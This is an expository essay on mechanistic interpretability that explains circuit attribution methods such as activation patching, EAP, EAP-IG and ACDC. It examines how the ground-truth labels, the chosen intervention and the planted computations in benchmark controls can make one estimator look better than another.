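# Designing ground-truth controls for circuit attribution methods without favouring one estimator

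## Circuit attribution and why it needs cases with known answers

Circuit attribution is a group of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Given a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, an attribution method scores each part of the network, and the high-scoring parts make up a proposed circuit. Researchers then study the circuit in place of the whole network, edit it, or prune away the rest. These uses all depend on the method having picked the right parts. Nobody knows the right parts of an ordinary trained network, so researchers also test the methods on networks in which they have built a circuit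 themselves. How they build these tests can determine which method scores best.

### The computation graph and patching

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which are blocks of feed-forward neurons, transform the information at each position. Every head and MLP layer reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so each one can directly influence any later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, represent this as a directed graph called the computation graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP layers, an edge leads from each node to every node downstream of it, and a node's input is the sum of what arrives along its incoming edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges said to carry out a particular behaviour.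 GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges in this graph.

The most studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

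To find the parts responsible, researchers compare a clean input, which produces the behaviour, with a matched corrupt input, which changes or removes it. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the sentence by replacing the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the same sentence frame. The choice of corrupt input partly determines what they are studying. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupt sentence swaps in a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one rather than simply producing the right name.

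In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input of the pair and stores its activations, then runs it on the other input with one activation replaced by its stored value, and measures how much the output changes. Noising patches a corrupt value into the clean run, and denoising patches a clean value into the corrupt run. Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one chosen node receives.

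Ablation means replacing an activation to delete the information in it. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or the value from another input (resample ablation, also called patching). Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a typical non-zero value. Averaging over many sentences of the same form keeps the information they share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, and deletes the information that varies, such as which name it is.

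### How the main methods score an edge

Exact patching takes each edge in turn and measures what happens to an output metric $L$ when that edge alone carries its corrupt value. In the notation of Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the importance of an edge $E$ is

$$|L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})|$$

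where "do" marks an intervention that forces the edge to the value $e_{\text{corr}}$. Every edge needs its own run of the network. Syed and colleagues could afford this on the small model they used for a task of completing Python documentation strings, but not on GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with one gradient. Corrupting the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, the corrupt output of $u$ minus its clean output. If the loss responded to that input along a straight line, the change in loss would be this difference multiplied by the slope, and EAP uses exactly that product as the score:

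$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean sentence $s$. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. These scores can be inaccurate when the loss is curved. For example, if the loss is flat at the clean value, an edge's score is near zero even if actually patching the edge would change the loss a lot. The method fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the original output (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), because the divergence has its minimum at the clean run and every gradient there is zero.

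EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows a remedy called integrated gradients from earlier work on scoring input words. It takes the gradient at $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupt input to the clean one and averages:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

The symbols $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupt sentences, so the network runs on blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$. To see how EAP and EAP-IG differ, suppose an edge carries the number $a$, equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupt one, and the output is $2a$ capped at 1. Patching the edge lowers the output by 1. EAP estimates no effect because the slope at $a = 1$ is zero. If $a$ moves in step with the blend, the slopes at EAP-IG's five points are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average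 to an estimated effect of 0.8.

ACDC avoids the linear approximation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate the search that researchers had been doing by hand. It begins with the full graph $G$ and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it removes one incoming edge, meaning that the edge now carries its corrupt value, and every edge removed earlier stays removed. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far, the edge $e$ goes for good when

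$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ that the user sets. The price is a forward pass per candidate edge and some dependence on the order of visits, which changed the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

Mask learning finds a circuit by optimisation. It keeps the network's weights fixed, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1 for keeping or dropping it, and trains these values by gradient descent. The loss has two terms, one for preserving the network's output and one that penalises keeping many components. In subnetwork probing, as Conmy and colleagues adapted it, the mask value blends a component's clean activation with its corrupt one, and is rounded to 0 or 1 at the end of training. Edge pruning learns a mask over edges instead. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic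 Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective of IBCircuit, a more recent variant, as $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$, where the second term pushes the mask towards sparsity.

### Estimand and estimator

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the quantity a procedure is meant to measure, from the estimator, the procedure that computes or approximates it. Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG have the same estimand, the effect of corrupting one edge while everything else stays clean. Exact patching computes this effect and the other two approximate it, which is why Hanna and colleagues call patching scores the ground truth for both. ACDC instead measures the effect of removing an edge from a network that has already lost many others. Mask learning looks for a small set of edges that together preserve the output, rather than measuring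 the effect of any single edge.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network in which two identical chains of nodes run in parallel and feed into an OR operation, so either chain is enough to produce the output. Corrupting an edge in one chain does not change the output, so exact patching by noising scores every edge in both chains at zero. ACDC discards the first chain it reaches and must then keep the other. A mask with a sparsity penalty also tends to keep only one chain. Denoising gives the last edge of each chain full credit, because restoring either one restores the output. Each result is correct for its own estimand, but most would count as failures against an answer key that lists both chains.

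Real comparisons mix the two sources of error. Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores matched exact patching scores weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and concluded that EAP overstated effects by roughly a factor of two. Yet EAP agreed with human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits often reproduced the network's behaviour better than EAP's did, although its estimation error was not consistently smaller. On a task of naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leading to "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit that reproduced the behaviour fully, while circuits built from the true patching scores did not. Because EAP-IG approximates those scores, its accuracy in estimating them cannot explain why it did better. A method's rank therefore depends both on how well it computes its estimand and on how closely that estimand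 agrees with what the test measures.

### Why human-found circuits make weak ground truth

On ordinary models, the methods disagree substantially. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares EAP-IG with RelP, a related method that replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back layer by layer, on six tasks in five language models. The two methods' component scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either), whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, and without a known answer nobody can tell which method was more accurate.

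Early comparisons used published circuits as the answer key. For the indirect-object task, this was Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They found it by working back from the output step by step with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. Because such a key reflects what patching can reveal, it favours methods that approximate patching.

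The same circuit is also incomplete by its finders' own tests. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then kept 87% of the network's logit difference when they mean-ablated everything outside it. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently, leaving their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

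Conmy and colleagues, who used published circuits as answer keys, expected them to contain superfluous edges and to lack more important ones; the indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges. Syed and colleagues also listed the imperfection of human-found circuits among their limitations. Negative heads, which push against the right answer, are a further problem. Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit, but ACDC failed to recover them when it optimised the logit difference. Published descriptions of what a component does can also be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head, and found that over 150 text samples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. This result concerns the head's role, not whether it belongs in the circuit,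 but it is a reason to treat published analyses as hypotheses.

### Why faithfulness alone is circular

Researchers can measure faithfulness without knowing the true circuit, by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and checking how closely the network still reproduces its original output. But some of the methods under comparison optimise this same quantity. ACDC tests faithfulness edge by edge to decide which edges to keep, and mask learning trains on a faithfulness loss. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason that confirming a circuit is an especially severe problem for automatic methods. A high score shows that the optimisation succeeded, but not that the network really works as the circuit describes. Testing on held-out sentences guards against overfitting to particular examples, but not against overfitting to the faithfulness measure.

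Conmy and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they ran the methods on reset networks, which lack the trained ability. Subnetwork probing could still improve its score, most clearly with zero ablation, and they took this as a sign that it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist. The parallel chains show the opposite problem, because either chain alone is perfectly faithful even though the network uses both.

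The circularity has limits. Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution methods scored near the top, alongside mask learning, on measures derived from faithfulness, and EAP does not train on faithfulness. Faithfulness is also the right measure for someone who wants a small subnetwork that works by itself. But it is biased as the only measure for comparing methods, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the score depends on the ablation used.

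### Planted circuits and the neutral control

To know the correct circuit in advance, researchers can plant one in a network by compiling it into the weights, training the network to follow it, or inserting it into an existing model. Gupta and colleagues built 86 small transformers with planted circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained one for the indirect-object task. Because they had a list of the circuit's members, they could report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member.

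However, a known list does not make the comparison fair. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation, but did poorly on both with activations from corrupt inputs. The networks and the search procedure were the same, so a team that had tried only one kind of ablation would have reported that the method was either flawless or bad.

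Bias can get into a planted control through its ground-truth labels, the list of nodes or edges that belong to the planted circuit. If the designer patches every edge and lists those above a threshold, the list is simply the output of exact patching. EAP and EAP-IG then earn credit for approximating it, and ACDC loses credit wherever redundancy makes its answer differ. (Even a list taken from the design can be right under one ablation and wrong under another.)

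The planted computation can also favour one estimator. If every planted step is linear, EAP is exact, so its main weakness doesn't appear. But if a step is capped, like the toy output above, EAP misses an edge that EAP-IG finds.

Scoring can also favour some methods over others. Faithfulness favours methods that optimise it. AUROC needs a ranking of all the edges, which EAP produces in a single run. A single ACDC run gives only a yes or no for each edge, so the evaluator has to repeat it at many thresholds and decide how to join the results into a curve.

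A control is neutral if its labels, difficulty and scoring do not depend on a quantity that only one of the compared estimators computes. Neutrality therefore depends on which methods are being compared. Labels from exact patching are fair to EAP and EAP-IG, which both estimate the exact patching effect, but they stop being fair when ACDC is added to the comparison. The methods do not have to score equally on a neutral control, since one of them may be worse at finding the planted circuit. Difficulty is the easiest part of the definition to violate by accident. Suppose a designer trains several candidate networks and keeps the ones on which EAP gives sensible scores, even if only to check that the planting worked. This selects for large gradients at the clean input, so every other method is tested on networks chosen to suit EAP.

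## Deciding what the ground-truth labels assert

A designer who plants a circuit has to label which nodes or edges belong to it. Even if the designer chose every weight, "this edge is in the circuit" is neither true nor false until someone defines what counts as removing the edge, because an edge can matter under one ablation and make no difference under another. The designer therefore has to choose the intervention before writing the labels, and preferably before building the network.

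### Six choices behind a circuit claim

Miller and colleagues divide the intervention into six choices: granularity, component type, replacement value, token positions, direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it (its complement). They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two made the same choice on all six.

Granularity is how finely the designer divides the network. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, heads split into their query, key and value inputs (which determine where a head looks and what it copies), or single neurons. If nobody examined a part of the network, its absence from the list of circuit members is little evidence that the part plays no role. The published indirect-object circuit omits GPT-2 small's first MLP layer because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues replaced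 that layer's activation with its value on another input, the output changed in 99.9% of 10,000 samples. A method that reports this layer has found a real effect, but it would be marked wrong if the labels treated every unlisted node as a non-member.

A label's component type is the part of the network it applies to, which can be a node, an edge or a branch (a complete path from input to output). Branches are the most specific, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them is often impractical. Confusing the types changes results. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which gave the 87% score. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favoured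 the right name more strongly than the full network did.

The replacement value can be zero, an average, the value from another input, or the value that results from adding random noise to the token embeddings. Averages and resampled values both keep the network close to its usual range of activations, but they have different effects. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which Pythia-2.8B names which of three sports a famous player plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the corrupt prompt always named a player of a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

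A label can apply at every token position or only at some. The published circuit for completing Python docstrings specifies positions, but the original test did not restrict the circuit to them. When Miller and colleagues did so, its faithfulness dropped sharply, which suggests that the network does important computation for the task at other positions.

The remaining two choices, direction and set, combine into four tests:

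| Starting run | Activations replaced | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit, with corrupt values | Performance collapses |
| Clean | Complement, with corrupt values | Performance survives |
| Corrupt | Circuit, with clean values | Performance returns |
| Corrupt | Complement, with clean values | Performance stays absent |

A set of edges can pass one of these tests and fail another, particularly where the network has redundant paths. The two middle tests both measure whether the circuit is enough for the task, but replacing the complement during a clean run is stricter, because only the circuit's edges then carry information from the clean input. Restoring clean values to the circuit during a corrupt run lets that information also travel onward through edges outside the circuit.

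Miller and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a circuit specified as edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one specified at certain positions should be tested at those positions. They argue that the other choices often have no correct answer apart from the question being asked. For example, someone who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation, while someone who wants only the mechanism that selects which name should use mean ablation.

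### The positional edge in X-Proportion

Complete knowledge of the network does not remove the ambiguity. One of the two compiled networks that Conmy and colleagues used, X-Proportion, is a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a short program. At each position it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so for "a x b x" it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program does not use the first attention layer or the second MLP layer. The computation runs as follows:

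1. The input supplies a token and a position code at each position.
2. MLP 0, in the first layer, reads the token and marks whether it is "x".
3. Head 1.0, in the second layer, averages these marks over the current and earlier positions.
4. The average goes to the output.

To carry out step 3, head 1.0 needs information about which positions come earlier. It reads the position codes through a direct edge from the input and uses nothing else that the edge carries.

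Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on what replaces its value. Zero ablation removes the position codes, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones and the answer becomes wrong, which places the edge in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value from another sequence, but the code for the second position is the same in every sequence. The head therefore receives the same position information as before and the output does not change, so the edge is outside the circuit.

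The same reasoning gives a label for other replacements:

| Replacement on the edge from the input to head 1.0 | Position codes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Destroyed | In the circuit |
| Mean, taken separately at each position | Intact | Not in the circuit |
| Mean, taken over all positions together | Identical everywhere, so useless | In the circuit |
| Another sequence with normal position codes | Intact | Not in the circuit |
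| Another sequence with randomised position codes | Scrambled | In the circuit |

"Resample ablation" does not fully specify the label, because the label also depends on how the corrupt inputs differ from the clean ones. Conmy and colleagues noticed this and describe randomising the position codes in the corrupt inputs, because otherwise ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position. It is unclear how this fits with the low scores they report for corrupt inputs. Miller and colleagues analyse the case in which position codes do not vary.

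Conmy and colleagues' answer key included the positional edge. They scored three methods against it: ACDC, subnetwork probing, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of ablating them. The second network, Reverse, reverses a list. The edge-level AUROCs were:

| Network | Replacement used by the methods | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
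|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Corrupt input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| X-Proportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Corrupt input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

On Reverse, HISP scores best when the replacement values come from corrupt inputs, and ACDC scores best when they are zeros, although the network and the ground-truth labels are the same in both cases. Such a ranking depends on how well each method's replacement values match those used to define the labels.

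Miller and colleagues instead changed the labels to list only the edges that resample ablation requires. Methods that used resampling had failed to recover the full circuit against the zero-ablation labels, but all three methods recovered the circuits of both networks perfectly against the new ones. ACDC's improvement is the cleanest evidence for the effect of the labels, because ACDC already patched individual edges. Subnetwork probing and HISP originally worked on nodes, and Miller and colleagues also rewrote them to work on edges, so their improvement combines the effects of two changes. Because all three methods score perfectly with matching labels, these two networks are too easy a test to rank them.

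### Labels from the program and labels from measured effects

A designer can label edges in two ways. For structural labels, the designer includes an edge in the circuit if the program sends a value along it that a later step uses. For effect-based labels, the designer includes every edge whose measured patching effect exceeds a threshold.

Structural labels do not depend on running any estimator, which is a large advantage for neutrality. But they include edges whose values never vary, which favours methods that use zero ablation and penalises methods that resample, as in X-Proportion. They can also include parts with no measurable effect. In one of Gupta and colleagues' networks, the labels place a node in the circuit even though replacing its value with the value from another input changed none of the outputs, to two decimal places. A method that relies on resampling has no evidence that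 such a node belongs in the circuit.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares the edges found by three methods with the known edges in 16 of Gupta and colleagues' networks. Missed edges made up about 81% of errors for CircuitLasso (which uses a sparsity constraint), 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. The methods may be overlooking edges that the networks use. But a labelled edge would also count as missed if the intervention did not change its value, and the totals do not distinguish between these cases. A designer can distinguish them by checking whether the method's intervention changes the value of each missed edge.

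Effect-based labels avoid this mismatch, because every listed edge has an effect under the chosen intervention. But they favour estimators that approximate the measurement, and they depend on whether the designer removes edges singly or together. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour relies on fewer edges, and reports both measurements for the indirect-object task. Cutting all of the resulting circuit's edges together left a median accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut alone. Labels made by patching one edge at a time would have left out most of a circuit that the model relies on.

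The threshold can matter just as much. Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit in one of their networks, which outputs numbers rather than categories, and counted an output as correct if it stayed within a set tolerance of the original. Accuracy was 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1 and 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25. Whether "removing these nodes does not change the output" is true therefore depends on the tolerance the designer picks.

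Miller and colleagues' treatment of X-Proportion suggests a better option than either kind of label alone. They labelled the positional edge by reading the program to see what the edge carried and working out whether resampling would change it, rather than by measuring the edge's effect. A designer can do the same for every edge by writing down the variable it carries and labelling the edge a member if the named intervention changes that variable and the output depends on the change. These labels are specific to an intervention, but they do not come from any of the estimators being compared. Where paths are redundant, the designer must also say whether "depends" refers to removing the edge alone or along with others.

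This rule requires a network whose variables the designer knows edge by edge. Compiled networks meet that condition, but trained ones only partly do. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks so that replacing the value of a node outside the circuit with its value on another input would leave the output unchanged. Such a node can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. In their tests, resample or mean ablation of nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect, but zero ablation could have a large one. In one network, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of outputs, and zeroing the most influential one changed all of them. In another, zeroing the circuit's own nodes changed nothing, while zeroing an outside node changed 10% of outputs.

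Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. The constants explain much of the disagreement but do not establish which possibility is correct. For most of these networks, "not in the circuit" is correct if it means that the output does not depend on how the node varies between task inputs, but wrong if it means that the node can be deleted.

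### Node labels and edge labels

Many controls label nodes, while EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC score edges. Converting between node and edge labels changes what the labels mean.

Conmy and colleagues converted the node scores of subnetwork probing and HISP into edge scores by including every edge that joins two important nodes. But two nodes can both be important without exchanging anything useful, so a method that identifies every node correctly can still get the edges wrong. With zero ablation, subnetwork probing had a node-level AUROC of 1.000 on both compiled networks but edge-level AUROCs of only 0.829 and 0.801, and the conversion is a likely cause of the drop.

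Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, wanted to run Gupta and colleagues' circuits with software that keeps or replaces individual edges. The benchmark's own evaluation keeps or replaces whole nodes, so they had to convert the labels. The obvious conversion, keeping only the edges drawn in the benchmark's circuit graph, silently changes the computation. When the original evaluation keeps a node, every later node receives that node's true output, but the graph shows only some of those connections, so keeping just the listed edges cuts off the rest.

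They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node, which raised the count from 30 edges to 587 for one task and from 10 to 72 for the smallest of their ten tasks. They compared the converted circuit with the original under resample, mean and zero ablation, on two sets of 100 prompts. For all ten tasks, the answers agreed at every scored position and the raw output scores differed by less than $8 \times 10^{-13}$, which is rounding error. They left out a further task, a version of the indirect-object task, because its conversion remained unresolved.

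This check shows that the two versions run the same computation on those prompts, but not that all 587 edges carry information the task needs. Geng and colleagues used the larger set to run the circuit and to set a size for the circuits they compared with it. It suits those purposes, but it would be misleading as ground truth for AUROC, because a method that found exactly the 30 edges in the graph would appear to miss 557 others. A designer who needs both should publish two separate lists, one of the edges that belong to the circuit and one of the edges to keep when running it.

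In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must predict "D". They evaluated each circuit twice, once keeping only the edges ACDC had selected and once keeping every outgoing edge of any node from which a selected edge starts. Keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a control uses node labels, evaluating circuits with these extra edges can make an edge method's circuit look complete even when the method reports far too few edges.

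Their results also raise the question of whether more than one edge list can be correct. Repeated ACDC runs on the same kind of input selected different edges, yet the resulting circuits worked on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most input conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These are ordinary trained models, so nobody knows their true circuits. But a network trained to follow a planted circuit could also develop spare paths. Unless the designer has ruled this out, they cannot tell whether a method that returns a different working circuit is wrong.

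### One stated intervention or several label sets

Since labels depend on the intervention, a designer can either choose one intervention and state it, or publish a separate label set for each.

Fixing one intervention is simpler and tests all the methods on the same question. *Circuit Condensation* does this for circuits found in trained models. It uses resample ablation in every comparison and states that its edge counts do not mean the circuit works when all other activity is zero. That warning is necessary because a reader who knew only the edge counts could easily assume that all the circuits worked in isolation. Under mean ablation, circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two of the models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

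A fixed intervention, however, disadvantages methods designed around a different one. Publishing several label sets addresses this, and it takes little work for a compiled network because the designer can derive every set from the same program. In X-Proportion, the zero-ablation and resample-ablation sets differ only in the positional edge. Several sets also help explain errors. If a method misses an edge that is in one set but not another, the choice of intervention may be responsible.

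But several label sets make selective reporting possible, since the developers of a method can emphasise the set on which it scores best. And if each method is scored against the set that suits it, the scores measure different things and can't be used to rank the methods. For trained networks, the design may not provide the extra sets. Gupta and colleagues' training constrained what happens under resampling, so zero-ablation labels for their networks would have to come from measured effects, which brings back the bias of effect-based labels.

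Fixing one intervention is the better default for comparing attribution methods. The designer should choose it before running any method, configure every method to use it where possible, and rank the methods only on the labels it defines. Additional label sets are worth publishing when they follow from the design, but they should be used to diagnose errors, not to produce alternative rankings. A method that cannot use the chosen intervention belongs in a separate comparison.

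### What a label specification must contain

- The computation graph, including how finely it divides the heads and which parts have no label because nobody examined them.
- Whether the members are nodes, edges or branches, with the rule for any conversion and the check that it preserved the computation.
- The replacement value and its source: the exact corrupt inputs or the data behind an average, including what happens to position codes.
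- The token positions at which each label applies.
- The direction of patching, whether it targets the circuit or its complement, and whether components are removed singly or together.
- The output metric and the size of change that counts as an effect.
- Whether each label comes from the design or from a measurement, and which procedure made the measurement.
- Whether a different circuit that also works counts as correct.

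## How the planted computation decides which estimator looks good

A control can favour one method even if the designer has fixed the intervention and labelled every edge correctly for it, because attribution methods respond differently to the function the planted components compute. If a network adds up the contributions of two components, the methods all agree on how much credit each component gets. If it needs both components at once, or either one, or a value above some threshold, the methods disagree, and some give a score of zero to a component that matters. These disagreements appear in formulas small enough to work out by hand, and researchers have found the same patterns in ordinary language models.

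### Five computations scored in four ways

Let $a$ and $b$ be the values that two components send to the output. Each is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupt one, and $f(a,b)$ is the network's output. There are four natural ways to score $a$:

- Noising: $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$, the drop in output when $a$ alone takes its corrupt value.
- Denoising: $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$, the gain in output when $a$ alone takes its clean value.
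- Gradient: the slope of $f$ with respect to $a$ at the clean point, multiplied by the clean value minus the corrupt value, which is 1. Apart from the sign convention, this is EAP's score.
- Integrated gradients: the average of that slope at $a = b = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7$ and $0.9$, the midpoints of five equal steps from corrupt to clean. Both components move together, as they do in EAP-IG.

| Computation | Output | Noising | Denoising | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
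|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | $ab$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | $a+b-ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturation | $1-(1-a)^4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Sharp threshold | $1/(1+e^{-100(a-0.6)})$ | 1 | 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

In the additive circuit, changing $a$ by 1 changes the output by 1 whatever $b$ is, so all four scores agree.

The AND circuit needs both components. Corrupting $a$ in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising gives $a$ full credit. Restoring $a$ in the corrupt run leaves the output at 0 because $b$ is still 0, so denoising gives it none. The slope with respect to $a$ equals $b$, which is 1 at the clean point but averages 0.5 over the five midpoints.

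In the OR circuit, either component alone is enough to make the output 1. Corrupting only $a$ therefore leaves the output at 1, and restoring only $a$ returns it to 1. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is 0 at the clean point and again averages 0.5 along the path.

The saturating function rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its slope, $4(1-a)^3$, is 0 at the clean point, so the gradient there attributes no effect to the component. At the midpoints the slopes are 2.916, 1.372, 0.5, 0.108 and 0.004, and their average of 0.98 is close to the true effect. Patching is unaffected because it uses only the values at the two ends.

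The threshold function is flat except in a narrow band around $a = 0.6$. All five midpoints miss that band, and the slope at the nearest two, 0.5 and 0.7, is only about 0.005. Integrated gradients therefore fail along with the plain gradient, but this result depends on where the points fall. Hanna and colleagues' formula for EAP-IG uses the points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If $a$ moves in step with the blend of inputs, one of these points lands on the threshold, where the slope is 25, and the average is 5, five times the true effect. With 20 midpoints the score would be 0.71, and with 50 it would be 1.00. A designer who puts every threshold at the same round number can decide the result by accident, so drawing the threshold positions at random is safer.

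An additive circuit cannot separate these methods, however large it is. With each of the other shapes, at least one method's score is wrong or reduced. Suppose a planted circuit has ten edges, four additive and six leading into OR gates. Noising gives a non-zero score to the four additive edges, and denoising to all ten. If the designer replaces the OR gates with AND gates, noising finds all ten edges and denoising finds only four. The two controls have the same size and number of gates, but they rank the methods in opposite orders.

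Some of the zeros in the table are estimation errors and others are not. On the saturating function, the noising effect is 1 but the gradient is 0, so EAP approximates its estimand badly, and a better approximation would fix the error. On the OR circuit, the noising effect really is 0, so EAP's score is correct and a better approximation wouldn't change it. A control that combines both shapes into a single score can't show whether a method's zeros come from poor approximation or from the estimand itself.

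### Swapping the clean and corrupt inputs

Whether a gate counts as AND or OR depends on which input the designer calls clean. Take the AND circuit and exchange the two inputs. The behaviour of interest is now an output of 0, which the designer can measure as $1-ab$. Write $a' = 1-a$ and $b' = 1-b$, so that each new variable is again 1 on the clean input. Then

$$1-ab = 1-(1-a')(1-b') = a'+b'-a'b'$$

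which is the OR formula. The network has not changed, but noising now gives 0 where it gave 1, denoising gives 1 where it gave 0, and the gradient at the new clean point is 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend noising for AND circuits and denoising for OR circuits, since each then finds all the components in one pass. This advice applies to a network together with a prompt pair, and in many tasks either prompt could be the clean one. For example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, pair "City: Barcelona, Country:" (answer "Spain") with "City: Beijing, Country:" (answer "China"), and nothing about the task makes the Barcelona prompt the clean one.

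For saturation, the swap instead moves the clean point to the steep end of the curve, where the slope is 4, so the gradient goes from missing the component to overstating its effect fourfold. A designer who runs every pair in both directions will see both errors. Averaging noising scores over the two directions gives 0.5 for both AND and OR, which removes the advantage of either gate but also makes them indistinguishable.

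### The Shapley value as another estimand

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides a group's total result among its members. It imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. With two components, $a$ joins either first or second, so its value is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac12\,[f(1,1)-f(0,1)]$$

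This is the average of the denoising and noising scores. For the five computations in the table, it is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. No planted component gets zero, and the values of all the components add up to the total change in output. The two noising scores, by contrast, add up to 2 for the AND circuit and 0 for the OR circuit, though the output changes by 1 in both.

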